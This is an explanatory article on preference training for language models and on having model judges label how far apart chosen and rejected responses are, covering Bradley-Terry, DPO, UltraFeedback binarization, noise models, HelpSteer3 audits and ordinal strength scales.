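# Using language models to label how far apart preferred and dispreferred responses are

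## Preference pairs, model judges and what a binary label leaves out

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a language model for a chat assistant. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to answer requests by imitating sample answers. In preference training, the developer supplies two responses for each prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as dispreferred, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the dispreferred one. The prompt and its two marked responses form a preference pair. Datasets usually label the responses "chosen" and "rejected". The model that learns from the pairs is called the student.

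Preference labels originally came from people. In most popular public datasets, they now come from a second language model, the judge, which rates or compares the responses. Besides picking a winner, a judge can estimate how much better that response is, in what respect, and how likely its verdict is to be correct. A label that includes any of this extra information is a gap label. Standard preference training gives the student only the direction, meaning which of the two responses won.

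### From comparisons to scores

Comparisons are attractive because they are cheap to make. Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing an expert answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. But a training algorithm needs numbers, and the usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

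P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

Here sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. Lambert (2026) makes explicit in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities.

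A reward model is a language model that estimates these hidden scores. The developer takes an existing model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number for each response, and trains it to minimize the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(score of preferred − score of dispreferred)

The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred response well above the dispreferred one, and large when it gets the order wrong. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the student then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the student learns to produce high-scoring responses without drifting too far from its starting point.

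This procedure produces graded scores from wins and losses alone, as chess ratings do. This is possible because the weaker player sometimes wins, and the wider the gap between two players, the more lopsided their record. Rafailov and colleagues make the same assumption in their derivation, where the comparisons are random draws from the raters' true preference probabilities, but a judge's labels need not behave like that.

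### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. Their argument starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. A coefficient, beta, sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution: the best student gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by e^(reward/beta) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward through the student's own probabilities. The reward of a response equals beta times the log of the ratio between its probability under the student and under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only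 differences between rewards, so the awkward prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from two language models and a set of pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × g)

g = [log π(A) − log ρ(A)] − [log π(B) − log ρ(B)]

A is the preferred response and B is the dispreferred one. Given the prompt, the student assigns A probability π(A) and the reference model assigns it probability ρ(A); log is the natural logarithm. The log-ratio gap, g, is how much more the student has raised the log-probability of A than that of B, relative to the reference model.

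Suppose beta is 0.1, a common setting, and the log-probability of A is −45 under the reference model and −40 under the student, a rise of 5. For B, the reference model gives −50 and the student −52, a fall of 2. The log-ratio gap g is then 5 − (−2) = 7, and beta × g is 0.7. The sigmoid of 0.7 is 0.668, so the loss is −log 0.668, or about 0.40. At the start of training, when the student and the reference model are identical, g is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the student had moved by the same amount in the wrong direction (g = −7), the loss would be 1.10.

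Each training step raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, scaled by beta × sigmoid(−beta × g). In the example, this multiplier has fallen from 0.050 at the start to 0.033 because the student already ranks the pair correctly. DPO therefore adjusts the multiplier to the student's progress on each pair, but not to how much better A is than B. Lambert counts this among the method's weaknesses, since DPO gives every pair equal weight even where the people or models who made the data could have supplied a richer label.

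### How model judges came to supply the labels

Training on a model's preferences goes back to work by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, without paying people to label harmful outputs. They gave a language model a conversation, two candidate responses and a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response, and had it pick a response in a multiple-choice format. This produced 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons for harmlessness, which they combined with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness to train one reward model. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant markedly more harmless than those trained on human labels alone.

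Bai and colleagues used the probabilities that the model assigned to answers (A) and (B) as training targets, so these first machine labels recorded close calls instead of reducing them to a binary choice. They report that such soft labels "led to much better results than hard labels" (zeros and ones). When the model reasoned in writing before answering, it nearly always chose one option decisively, which pushed the probabilities to the extremes. Limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent improved the results.

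Bai and colleagues had used both human and machine labels, so it was still unclear whether machine labels could replace human ones entirely. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared the two directly, using RLAIF to mean reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The team, at Google, trained one model on human preferences and another on the preferences of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and asked people to compare the outputs with those of a baseline that had no preference training. For summaries, people preferred the human-feedback model to the baseline 73% of the time and the AI-feedback model 71% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. Neither difference was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's responses harmless, against 76% of the human-feedback model's. Lee and colleagues, too, kept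 the judge's probabilities, such as 0.6 against 0.4. They averaged them over both orders of presentation because the judge's choice partly depended on which response came first.

An earlier estimate put the cost of machine labelling at less than a tenth of the human price, and the gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more and one from a strong model less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. A model judge tends to repeat its errors, so collecting more of its labels does not average them out.

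### UltraFeedback and its binarized version

The UltraFeedback dataset brought machine preferences into open research. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public collections and drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to small open models, so that the responses would differ in quality. GPT-4 also acted as the judge, giving each response separate scores from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep the scoring consistent, Cui and colleagues gave it a written description of each score, had it score the four responses to a prompt together, and asked for a reason with every score.

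The result is a rich record, with sixteen scores for every prompt. But DPO takes pairs. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, made the conversion that became standard. They averaged the aspect scores of each response, marked the response with the highest average as chosen, and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They could have taken the lowest-scoring response instead. They preferred a random one "to encourage diversity and make the DPO objective more challenging". The binarized set has about 61,000 training pairs, and the model that Tunstall and colleagues trained on it, Zephyr-7B, scored 7.34 out of 10 on the chat test MT-Bench, ahead of Meta's ten times larger Llama 2 Chat at 6.86. (GPT-4 graded that test as well, so the same judge supplied both the lessons and the marks.)

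Because the rejected response is drawn at random, pairs with very different score gaps can get the same training label. For example, if the four responses to a prompt have average scores of 4.75, 4.5, 3.25 and 1.5, the first becomes the chosen response, and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected one. The gap between the two may therefore be 0.25, 1.5 or 3.25 points.

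Small gaps are common. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two scores are less than one point apart in about half of the pairs, and less than half a point apart in 7,387 pairs, or roughly one in eight. Much of this is due to the selection rule. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applies different rules to the UltraFeedback prompts, using responses from a newer pool of models. The chosen responses average 4.75 and the rejected ones 3.81 under the original rule. Pairing the best response with the worst changes the averages to 4.93 and 1.61, which more than triples the gap.

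### Model-made labels in current training

Model judges began as a substitute for human labels and are now the usual way to build open preference data. Lambert writes that most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now consist of preferences in which a strong model rates the outputs of other models. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, sampled four responses to each prompt for a Japanese model family, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b score most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. It dropped pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge and collected no human preference labels, for lack of resources. It kept a pair only if the two responses differed by at least 1.0 on a composite score.

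Some preference pairs no longer involve a judge. Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned partly from pairs judged by a GPT model and partly from pairs in which a response from a large model (Qwen3 32B) was labelled chosen and one from a very small model (Qwen3 0.6B) rejected, on the presumption that the large model's response was better. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers tried to improve the judged pairs with a better judge and a newer pool of models, but this brought no gain over the older data and even did harm. They came to regard a large difference between the two responses as critical.

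In all three projects, the developers used the size of the difference between responses to decide which pairs to keep or how to build them. They then trained the student only on which response in each pair was preferred, without using the size of the difference.

### What the binary label leaves out

In one preference pair, someone asks how to clean a bathroom. The dispreferred response recommends mixing bleach with an acidic descaler, which releases chlorine gas, and the preferred response warns against it. In another pair, someone asks for a one-line summary of an article, and the two responses differ by an adjective. When training starts, the log-ratio gap is 0 for both pairs, so both have a loss of 0.69 and the same multiplier of 0.05. In *SP2DPO*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out to remove this uniform treatment of safety failures and matters of style.

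The Bradley-Terry model can recover graded scores from wins and losses, but only if the weaker response sometimes wins. If 55% of raters prefer one summary to the other, the right value of beta × g is 0.2, which at beta = 0.1 means a log-ratio gap of 2. If 99% of raters prefer the warning about chlorine gas, the right gap is about 46. With human labels drawn from many raters, the near-tie would go the other way in almost half of the comparisons, which would limit the student's log-ratio gap. In binarized UltraFeedback, the response with the higher average always wins. Apart from any randomness in GPT-4's scoring, a lead of a quarter of a point therefore gets the same label as a lead of three points, and the loss keeps falling as the log-ratio gap grows for both the summary and the chlorine gas warning. In practice, training stops after a few passes over the data, so neither gap grows without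 limit, but the stopping point doesn't depend on how far apart the responses were.

Binarizing also discards the kind of difference between two responses, because it reduces the four aspects to one verdict. A response that is helpful but partly false can have the same average score as one that is accurate but of little use. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, a single verdict has to favour one of them. Safety was not one of the four aspects that GPT-4 scored.

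A gap label would restore some of the information that a binary label leaves out. It might give the size of the difference, its category (for example, whether it mainly concerns safety, factual accuracy or style) or the judge's confidence that the difference is real and the direction right. UltraFeedback's original scores are still available, so they already provide a crude measure of size. Pang and colleagues subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and use the result to measure how difficult the pair is, which requires no further computation.

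## Distance in meaning, distance in quality and certainty about the preference

A judge that estimates how far apart two responses are could be estimating the difference in wording, the difference in meaning, the difference in quality, or the probability that raters prefer one response to the other. These quantities often rise together, as when a helpful answer is paired with gibberish. But each can be large while the others are small, and a training loss that uses one in place of another will then adjust the student by the wrong amount.

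### Four senses of distance

Difference in wording concerns only the text and is usually measured by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe preference pairs for a model that talks with autistic children during therapy. A language model acting as the therapist wrote a reply, and GPT-4.1 rewrote it as little as possible to make a pair in which one version affirmed the child's mistake or followed the child off the subject and the other did not. The two versions were 47% similar on average when the child had made a factual mistake, and 26% similar when the child had evaded the question. Lai and colleagues explain that a reply to an evasion involves a change of topic, which takes more edits. The measure therefore reflected the type of error, but it doesn't show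 which error does a child more harm.

Distance in meaning is how much the content of two responses differs. Researchers usually approximate it with an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with related content get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

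Difference in quality is how much better one response serves the request by some standard, such as accuracy or helpfulness. Nobody can compute it from the text alone, so a person or a model has to judge it. The magnitude in a gap label is an estimate of this difference.

Preference probability depends on the raters as well as the responses. A response that nearly every pharmacist prefers may win only half the votes of the general public. Confidence separately describes the judge's own certainty. He and colleagues prompt teacher models to rate their confidence that the gap is real and that the preference is "objectively justified". A lopsided vote does not guarantee that either is true.

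### Four constructed pairs

Four invented examples show that a pair can be high on one of these quantities and low on another. In the first, both responses explain how to take paracetamol, but one gives the adult limit as 4 grams in 24 hours, the standard figure, and the other as 9 grams, which can cause severe liver damage. The second pair is two paraphrases of the same explanation. The third is two equally good essays, one for banning cars from a city centre and one against. In the fourth, the responses are identical except for a typo in one. The entries below are estimates, not measurements.

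| Pair | Wording | Meaning | Quality | How raters divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit of a dose | One character | Small by embedding, large for the patient | Very large | Nearly all pharmacists choose 4 grams; people who don't know the limit split about evenly |
| Two paraphrases | Large | Almost none | Almost none | About evenly |
| Essays for opposite views | Large | Large | Almost none | According to their views on cars |
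| One typo | One character | None | Very small | Nearly everyone who notices it chooses the clean version |

The dose pair and the typo pair both have an edit distance of 1, but the difference in quality is large in the dose pair and small in the typo pair. An embedding model would probably also place the two dose answers very close together, since they share every word but one number.

The size of a quality difference can just as easily fail to match the probability that raters prefer the better response. Suppose that 95% of raters prefer the clean version to the one with the typo, and that 55% of lay raters prefer the correct dose. The Bradley-Terry model converts these shares into score differences by taking the logarithm of the odds: log(0.95/0.05) is 2.9 and log(0.55/0.45) is 0.2. The score difference for the typo is almost fifteen times as large as the one for the overdose, because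 the scores measure how reliably these raters choose one response, which has little to do with how serious the error is.

### Text similarity as a stand-in for quality

Distance in meaning takes little compute to measure with embeddings, but it can be a poor proxy for distance in quality. *HSCR* (2025), a training method for medical models that answer questions about images, ranks the dispreferred answers to a question by their semantic similarity to the preferred one, on the reasoning that a similar answer may be partly correct while a dissimilar one may be misleading. It then selects answers whose similarity scores differ by at least 0.1. This ranking would place the 9-gram answer near the top of the dispreferred answers, above a vague but harmless suggestion to ask a doctor.

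Little research directly compares the embedding or edit distance between two responses with the difference in quality people see between them. The closest studies each leave out part of the comparison. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured the cosine similarity between the two responses in each pair across four preference datasets. They found many more near-duplicates in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, whose responses come from one family of models, than in UltraFeedback. They also compared reward models trained only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8, which they called "high information", with models trained on random samples of the same size. Training on dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. They did not check whether the dissimilar pairs also had larger gaps in quality.

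Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared the hidden states of a language model, the internal numbers from which it computes its output, for pairs of responses. They found a strong correlation: the more similar the hidden states, the smaller the difference between the two responses' reward scores. But the scores came from a reward model, not from people, and the pairs included responses to different prompts. Responses to the same prompt are likely to be much closer in content, which makes their quality harder to tell apart by comparing hidden states.

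Similarity to the prompt doesn't identify the better response either. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines data in which the chosen and rejected responses have nearly identical distributions of similarity to their prompts, both peaking between about 0.75 and 0.85. Their average lengths are also nearly the same, at 956 and 940 characters. Both kinds of response are usually on topic, so raters must have other reasons for preferring one.

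### Why a larger gap might mean a more reliable label

Developers who use gap labels often assume that the direction is more trustworthy when the gap is large. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Each response to a prompt has a true quality score.
2. A rater perceives the difference between the two scores plus some random error, and picks the response that seems better.
3. The errors are symmetric and equally large, on average, for every pair.
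4. The gap label rises with the true difference.

If all four premises hold, errors are less likely to reverse a big difference than a small one, so a pair with a larger gap label is more likely to have the right direction. The Bradley-Terry model includes the first three premises. Within the model, reliability always increases with the gap, because the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred depends only on the score difference and rises with it.

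There is good evidence that people's choices are more often correct or consistent when the options differ more. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) reviews more than a century of experiments that found this when people picked the brighter light, the louder sound or the better gamble. For language models, Shen and colleagues cite earlier work on Meta's Llama 2, in which annotators agreed less often about responses of similar quality.

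The weak premise is that errors are equally large for every pair. An experiment published in 1969 by the psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo shows why. They asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas but different shapes. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when it had a different shape, even though the difference in area was the same. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices would estimate a difference of 1.7 for the first pair and 0.7 for the second.

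He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a family of models that can accommodate this result. The probability of choosing A over B depends on a ratio:

P(A preferred to B) = F([value of A − value of B] / distance between A and B)

F is an increasing function, such as the sigmoid, and the distance measures how different the options are in kind. For a fixed difference in value, a greater distance brings the probability closer to 50%. He and Natenzon find the same pattern when people choose between lotteries and when female túngara frogs choose mates by their calls.

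They also retell an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell, and the child still cannot decide between it and the pony. But the child immediately chooses the bicycle with the bell over the one without it.

The typo plays the same role as the bell. Suppose that raters split evenly between the essay against cars, which contains a typo, and the essay in favour of them. Suppose also that 95% of raters prefer the corrected version of the essay against cars to the original. A Bradley-Terry model that fits these preferences must give the original and the essay in favour of cars equal scores, so it predicts that 95% of raters will choose the corrected version over the essay in favour of cars. This prediction is implausible because correcting one typo is unlikely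 to win over nearly all the raters who favour cars.

If preferences between responses follow this pattern, then for a given difference in quality, raters find it harder to tell which of two responses is better when the responses differ more in content. Labels for pairs further apart in meaning would then be less reliable, whereas ranking pairs by similarity treats them as more reliable.

### When noise varies between prompts

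Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary with the prompt. In their model, a rater's impression of each response is its score plus a random error, and the typical size of the error depends on what the prompt asks for. With the error distribution that underlies Bradley-Terry, this gives:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid([score of A − score of B] / q)

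Here q is the noise scale of the prompt. The standard Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which q is 1 for every prompt.

Suppose one prompt asks for a unit conversion and another for a wedding toast. For the conversion, the score difference between the two responses is 2 and the noise scale is 1. For the toast, where tastes differ more, the score difference is 4 and the noise scale is 2. The probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred is sigmoid(2/1) for the conversion and sigmoid(4/2) for the toast, both 88%. If the noise scale for the toast were 4, its probability would fall to sigmoid(4/4), or 73%, and its label would be less reliable than the conversion's even though its score difference is twice as large.

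Collecting more votes cannot show which of these situations produced the 88%, because binary choices identify only the ratio of the score difference to the noise. Doubling every score for a prompt along with its noise scale leaves all the choice probabilities for that prompt unchanged, however many raters vote or responses they compare. A developer who fits a reward model to binary choices and reads its score differences as differences in quality is assuming that the noise is the same for every prompt, an assumption the developer cannot check from those choices.

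Strength labels could supply the missing information if they had fixed units. If raters could report whenever one response seemed better by more than 1 point, the probability of such a report would be sigmoid([difference − 1]/q). That is 73% for the conversion and 82% for the toast with a noise scale of 2, so the reports would distinguish the two cases. A verdict of "much better" resembles this kind of report. But raters may reserve those words for differences that stand out clearly from the noise, which would make the threshold higher for the toast than for the conversion. If the threshold grows in proportion to q, the probability again depends only on the ratio of the difference to q, and strength labels cannot separate the difference from the noise.

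Khorasani and colleagues prove exactly when known thresholds determine the noise scale of a single prompt. The prompt must have several comparisons, with thresholds that don't cancel out, and the proof treats the underlying comparison scores as known. Most prompts have only one pair of responses, so very little data meets even the first requirement. In their training data from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, 12 of 22,756 prompts had suitable comparisons between distinct responses. In its predecessor, HelpSteer2, none of 6,765 did. Their training method, UNM-DPO, therefore pools all the prompts and fits one small network to predict the noise scale from features of the prompt. UNM-DPO beat standard DPO in their tests, but they do not claim that the network recovers the true noise in the annotators' judgments.

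Symmetry is also an assumption, and without it the choices may not even show which response has the higher average value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that an option can be chosen most of the time and still have the lower average value. For example, if response A seems better by 1 point on 60% of occasions and response B seems better by 5 points on the other 40%, A is chosen more often, but B is better by 1.4 points on average. In this way, a breezy answer could be chosen more often than a careful one that matters a great deal to a minority.

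A majority of raters may slightly prefer A while a minority strongly prefers B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times to detect such cases, because people choose faster when the difference is large. If the raters who choose B are not much quicker than those who choose A, then their preference is not much stronger, and the majority choice can be trusted. Asking each rater to label the strength of their preference might serve a similar purpose, provided that raters use the scale in the same way.

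### An audit of human strength labels

The remaining premise is that the label tracks the true difference. People's true perceptions are not available for comparison, but a weaker test is to check whether another annotator is more likely to agree with annotators when they express a strong preference. Khorasani and colleagues ran this test on HelpSteer3 in an appendix to their September 2026 paper.

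*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which three to five people independently judged each pair of responses. They used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with steps for "better" and "slightly better" but no zero. The published dataset has 40,476 pairs and, according to NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* page, includes the individual votes of up to three annotators per pair. In one example on that page, which compares two programs for scrambling a sentence, all three annotators preferred the first, but one called it slightly better, one better and one much better.

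For the audit, Khorasani and colleagues hid one annotator's vote at a time. If all the remaining annotators preferred the same response, the researchers averaged the strengths of those votes, which gave a number from 1 to 3, and checked whether the hidden vote was for that response too. They fixed the strength bands and the criteria for success in advance. The main analysis covered 7,165 hidden votes on 2,467 pairs.

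| Average strength of the other votes | Hidden votes | Hidden votes in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between the strongest and weakest bands is 3.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32). The pair-by-pair correlation between strength and agreement is 0.29. In a larger portion of the data, with 57,566 hidden votes, the difference is 4.20 points and the correlation is 0.30. The result met all the criteria.

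However, NVIDIA had filtered the votes before publishing them, which largely determines this result. Wang and colleagues kept the three votes closest to one another for each pair and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points. A vote of −1 can remain alongside two votes of 1, because the spread is exactly 2. Alongside a vote of 2 or 3, the spread would be at least 3, and the pair would be dropped. The published data can therefore include a dissenting vote only where both of the other annotators chose "slightly better", so the two rates of 100% would have been the same whatever the annotators thought.

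The published counts fit this explanation exactly. If all three votes agreed on 2,349 of the pairs, each of those pairs would supply three hidden votes, or 7,047 altogether. If the votes split two to one on the other 118 pairs, each would supply only the dissenting vote, because hiding either of the others leaves two votes that disagree. The total is 7,165 hidden votes, and the 118 dissents are 3.65% of the 3,236 votes in the weakest band.

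The audit is therefore weak evidence that strong labels are more reliable. A proper test would need the votes that NVIDIA removed. Khorasani and colleagues note that the result doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equally large or that strength can serve as a calibrated probability. They add that it cannot distinguish a larger difference in quality from a larger difference relative to the noise.

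HelpSteer3 also gives a reason to doubt that strength words have a fixed meaning. Most of its general, science and coding pairs have overall labels near −2 or 2, while labels for its multilingual pairs cluster around 0. A different company recruited the annotators for the multilingual pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company that recruited the other annotators may have trained them, explicitly or not, to give stronger verdicts. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the responses differed less.

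### Strong preferences in opposite directions

Unfiltered votes look very different. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that the public versions left out or averaged away. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who marked their preferences as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a 1-point difference between the two scores as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as significant.

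Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where all the preferences were slight. They significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, so strong disagreement is fairly common before the data is filtered. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. It is 0.89 for the filtered HelpSteer3 votes, although better recruitment and quality control may explain part of the improvement.

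Most of the disagreement has causes other than careless annotators. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of the disputes, and ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%. Factual errors and other defects contributed to only 14% and 24%. An error can lead to a dispute when some annotators miss it or when they disagree about how much it matters.

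A preference probability of 50% can therefore have two causes. Every rater may find the choice hard and pick almost at random, as with the paraphrases. Or the raters may split into two camps, each sure of its choice, as with the essays about cars. One vote from each of a hundred people produces the same tally in both cases. The Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs a score difference of 0, and the varying-noise model can't distinguish them from the votes alone either. Repeated votes by the same people would separate the two cases, because only the undecided raters would change their minds. Strength labels also help, since raters in the two camps would choose "much better".

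Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models predict such disputes by assigning smaller score differences to pairs on which people strongly disagree. They measured the probability that a disputed pair would have a smaller score difference than an undisputed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every individual vote and not only on the majority choice. The size of the difference therefore did not indicate whether people would agree, although the models predicted which response an annotator would prefer with 64% to 68% accuracy.

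Model judges were just as decisive. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge a common prompt for comparing chat responses, and it declared a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and 76% of those on which they strongly disagreed. For HelpSteer2, both figures were 65%. A judge whose verdicts tracked the preference probability would have declared more ties among the disputed pairs.

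Estimating disagreement separately worked better. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict each response's average score and how much people's scores vary around it. These models predicted the preferred response as accurately as the ordinary ones, and their scores for detecting disputes rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A version that predicted the full distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate at predicting the preferred response. None of these models is a strong detector, but they pick up some of the disagreement that the gap misses.

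He and colleagues likewise instruct the teacher model that labels each pair to assess magnitude and confidence independently, and to lower the confidence when the preference is debatable or the original label may be wrong. By that standard, the dose pair should get high magnitude and high confidence even if lay raters split evenly over it, and the typo pair should get low magnitude and high confidence. The opposing essays should get low confidence, however strongly each side feels.

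## Scales for labelling the size of the difference

A judge can report the size of a difference in words, such as "slightly better", or as a number. Verbal labels have to be converted to numbers for training, and the kind of scale determines how a developer can use those numbers.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the grades has meaning. "Much better" is a larger difference than "better", but the scale doesn't specify how much larger. The codes 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 10 therefore represent "slightly better", "better" and "much better" equally well. Subtracting one code from another gives a result that depends on the choice of codes. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps stand for equal amounts. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20, and remains so after conversion to Fahrenheit.

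Developers label the size of the difference in four ways. They ask the judge to grade the difference in words, score the two responses separately and subtract, ask the judge for the difference as a number, or ask it which of two pairs has the larger gap.

### Verbal grades

Human annotators for Meta's Llama 3 marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta's training then merged the top two grades and discarded the pairs with the other two. This kind of filtering only requires the grades to be in the right order.

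Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts for chat models, has a judge compare two responses and give one of five verdicts: A>>B, A>B, A=B, B>A or B>>A. A double sign means significantly better, a single sign slightly better, and an equals sign a tie. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) used a similar five-point scale with three judges and coded the verdicts from +2 to −2. This coding treats the step from a tie to "slightly better" as equal to the step from "slightly better" to "much better". In 4,000 of the comparisons both responses were the same text, so the only correct verdict was a tie. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B called a tie at least 95% of the time, but Nemotron, a model from NVIDIA, did so only 42% of the time. Nemotron's average verdict was 0.92 in favour of the response shown first, which is close to "slightly better".

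Liu and colleagues propose defining each grade by the share of the population that prefers the response. "Slightly better" would mean that 75% prefer it and would be recorded as 0.75, with 0.5 for a tie and 1 for "better". Individual annotators can be wrong, as long as their labels average out to the true share. If the true share is 80% and the only options are 0, 0.5 and 1, the average is right when 60% of annotators choose "better" and 40% choose a tie. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, reward models trained on finer grades were more accurate than those trained on binary labels. Including a certain proportion of ties, which developers often throw away, also improved accuracy.

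But this unit measures how likely raters are to prefer one response, not how much better that response is, so the pair with the one-digit dosing error would count as nearly a tie among lay raters. The top grade also has no upper limit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share of 75% corresponds to a score difference of 1.1, and a share of 100% to an infinite one.

### How the choice of codes changes training

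In 2024 the AI company INF trained a reward model, INF-ORM, on about 80,000 preference pairs that GPT-4o had graded. A pair's grade was 1 if the preferred response was slightly better, 2 if it was better and 3 if it was much better, and INF multiplied the pair's ordinary loss by this grade during training. INF then replaced 1, 2, 3 with 1, 3, 10 and reports that performance improved. It reasoned that the score differences a reward model learns are sensitive to the spread of the grades.

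Three pairs, one of each grade, illustrate the effect of the change. A pair's influence on a training step is its code multiplied by sigmoid(−d), where d is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the dispreferred one. At the start, d is close to 0 for every pair, so the pairs' influence differs only because of their codes. Suppose later in training d has reached 0.5 for the "slightly better" pair, 1.5 for the "better" pair and 3 for the "much better" pair.

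| Codes and stage | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1, 2, 3 at the start | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 1, 3, 10 at the start | 7% | 21% | 71% |
| 1, 1, 1 later | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| 1, 2, 3 later | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| 1, 3, 10 later | 27% | 39% | 34% |

With the wider codes, the "much better" pair has ten times, rather than three times, the initial influence of the "slightly better" pair, although GPT-4o's verdicts are the same. The ordinary loss shifts influence towards pairs that the model doesn't yet separate well, and the wider codes offset more of this shift. In a real dataset, the shares also depend on how many pairs receive each grade.

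The codes are therefore a setting that a developer can tune, like a learning rate. Better results with 10 than with 3 would not mean that GPT-4o's "much better" stands for ten times the difference of its "slightly better". There is also little evidence that the new codes improved the model. INF-ORM led the leaderboard of RewardBench, a test of how often reward models pick the better response, with a score of 95.1 in December 2024, but INF had also changed the model's output layer and averaged two trained models. The model card gives no separate result for the new codes.

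### Scoring each response and subtracting

When a dataset already has a score for every response, as UltraFeedback does, subtracting one score from the other gives the size of the difference without further labelling. This assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and that the judge spreads its scores over the scale, which judges often fail to do.

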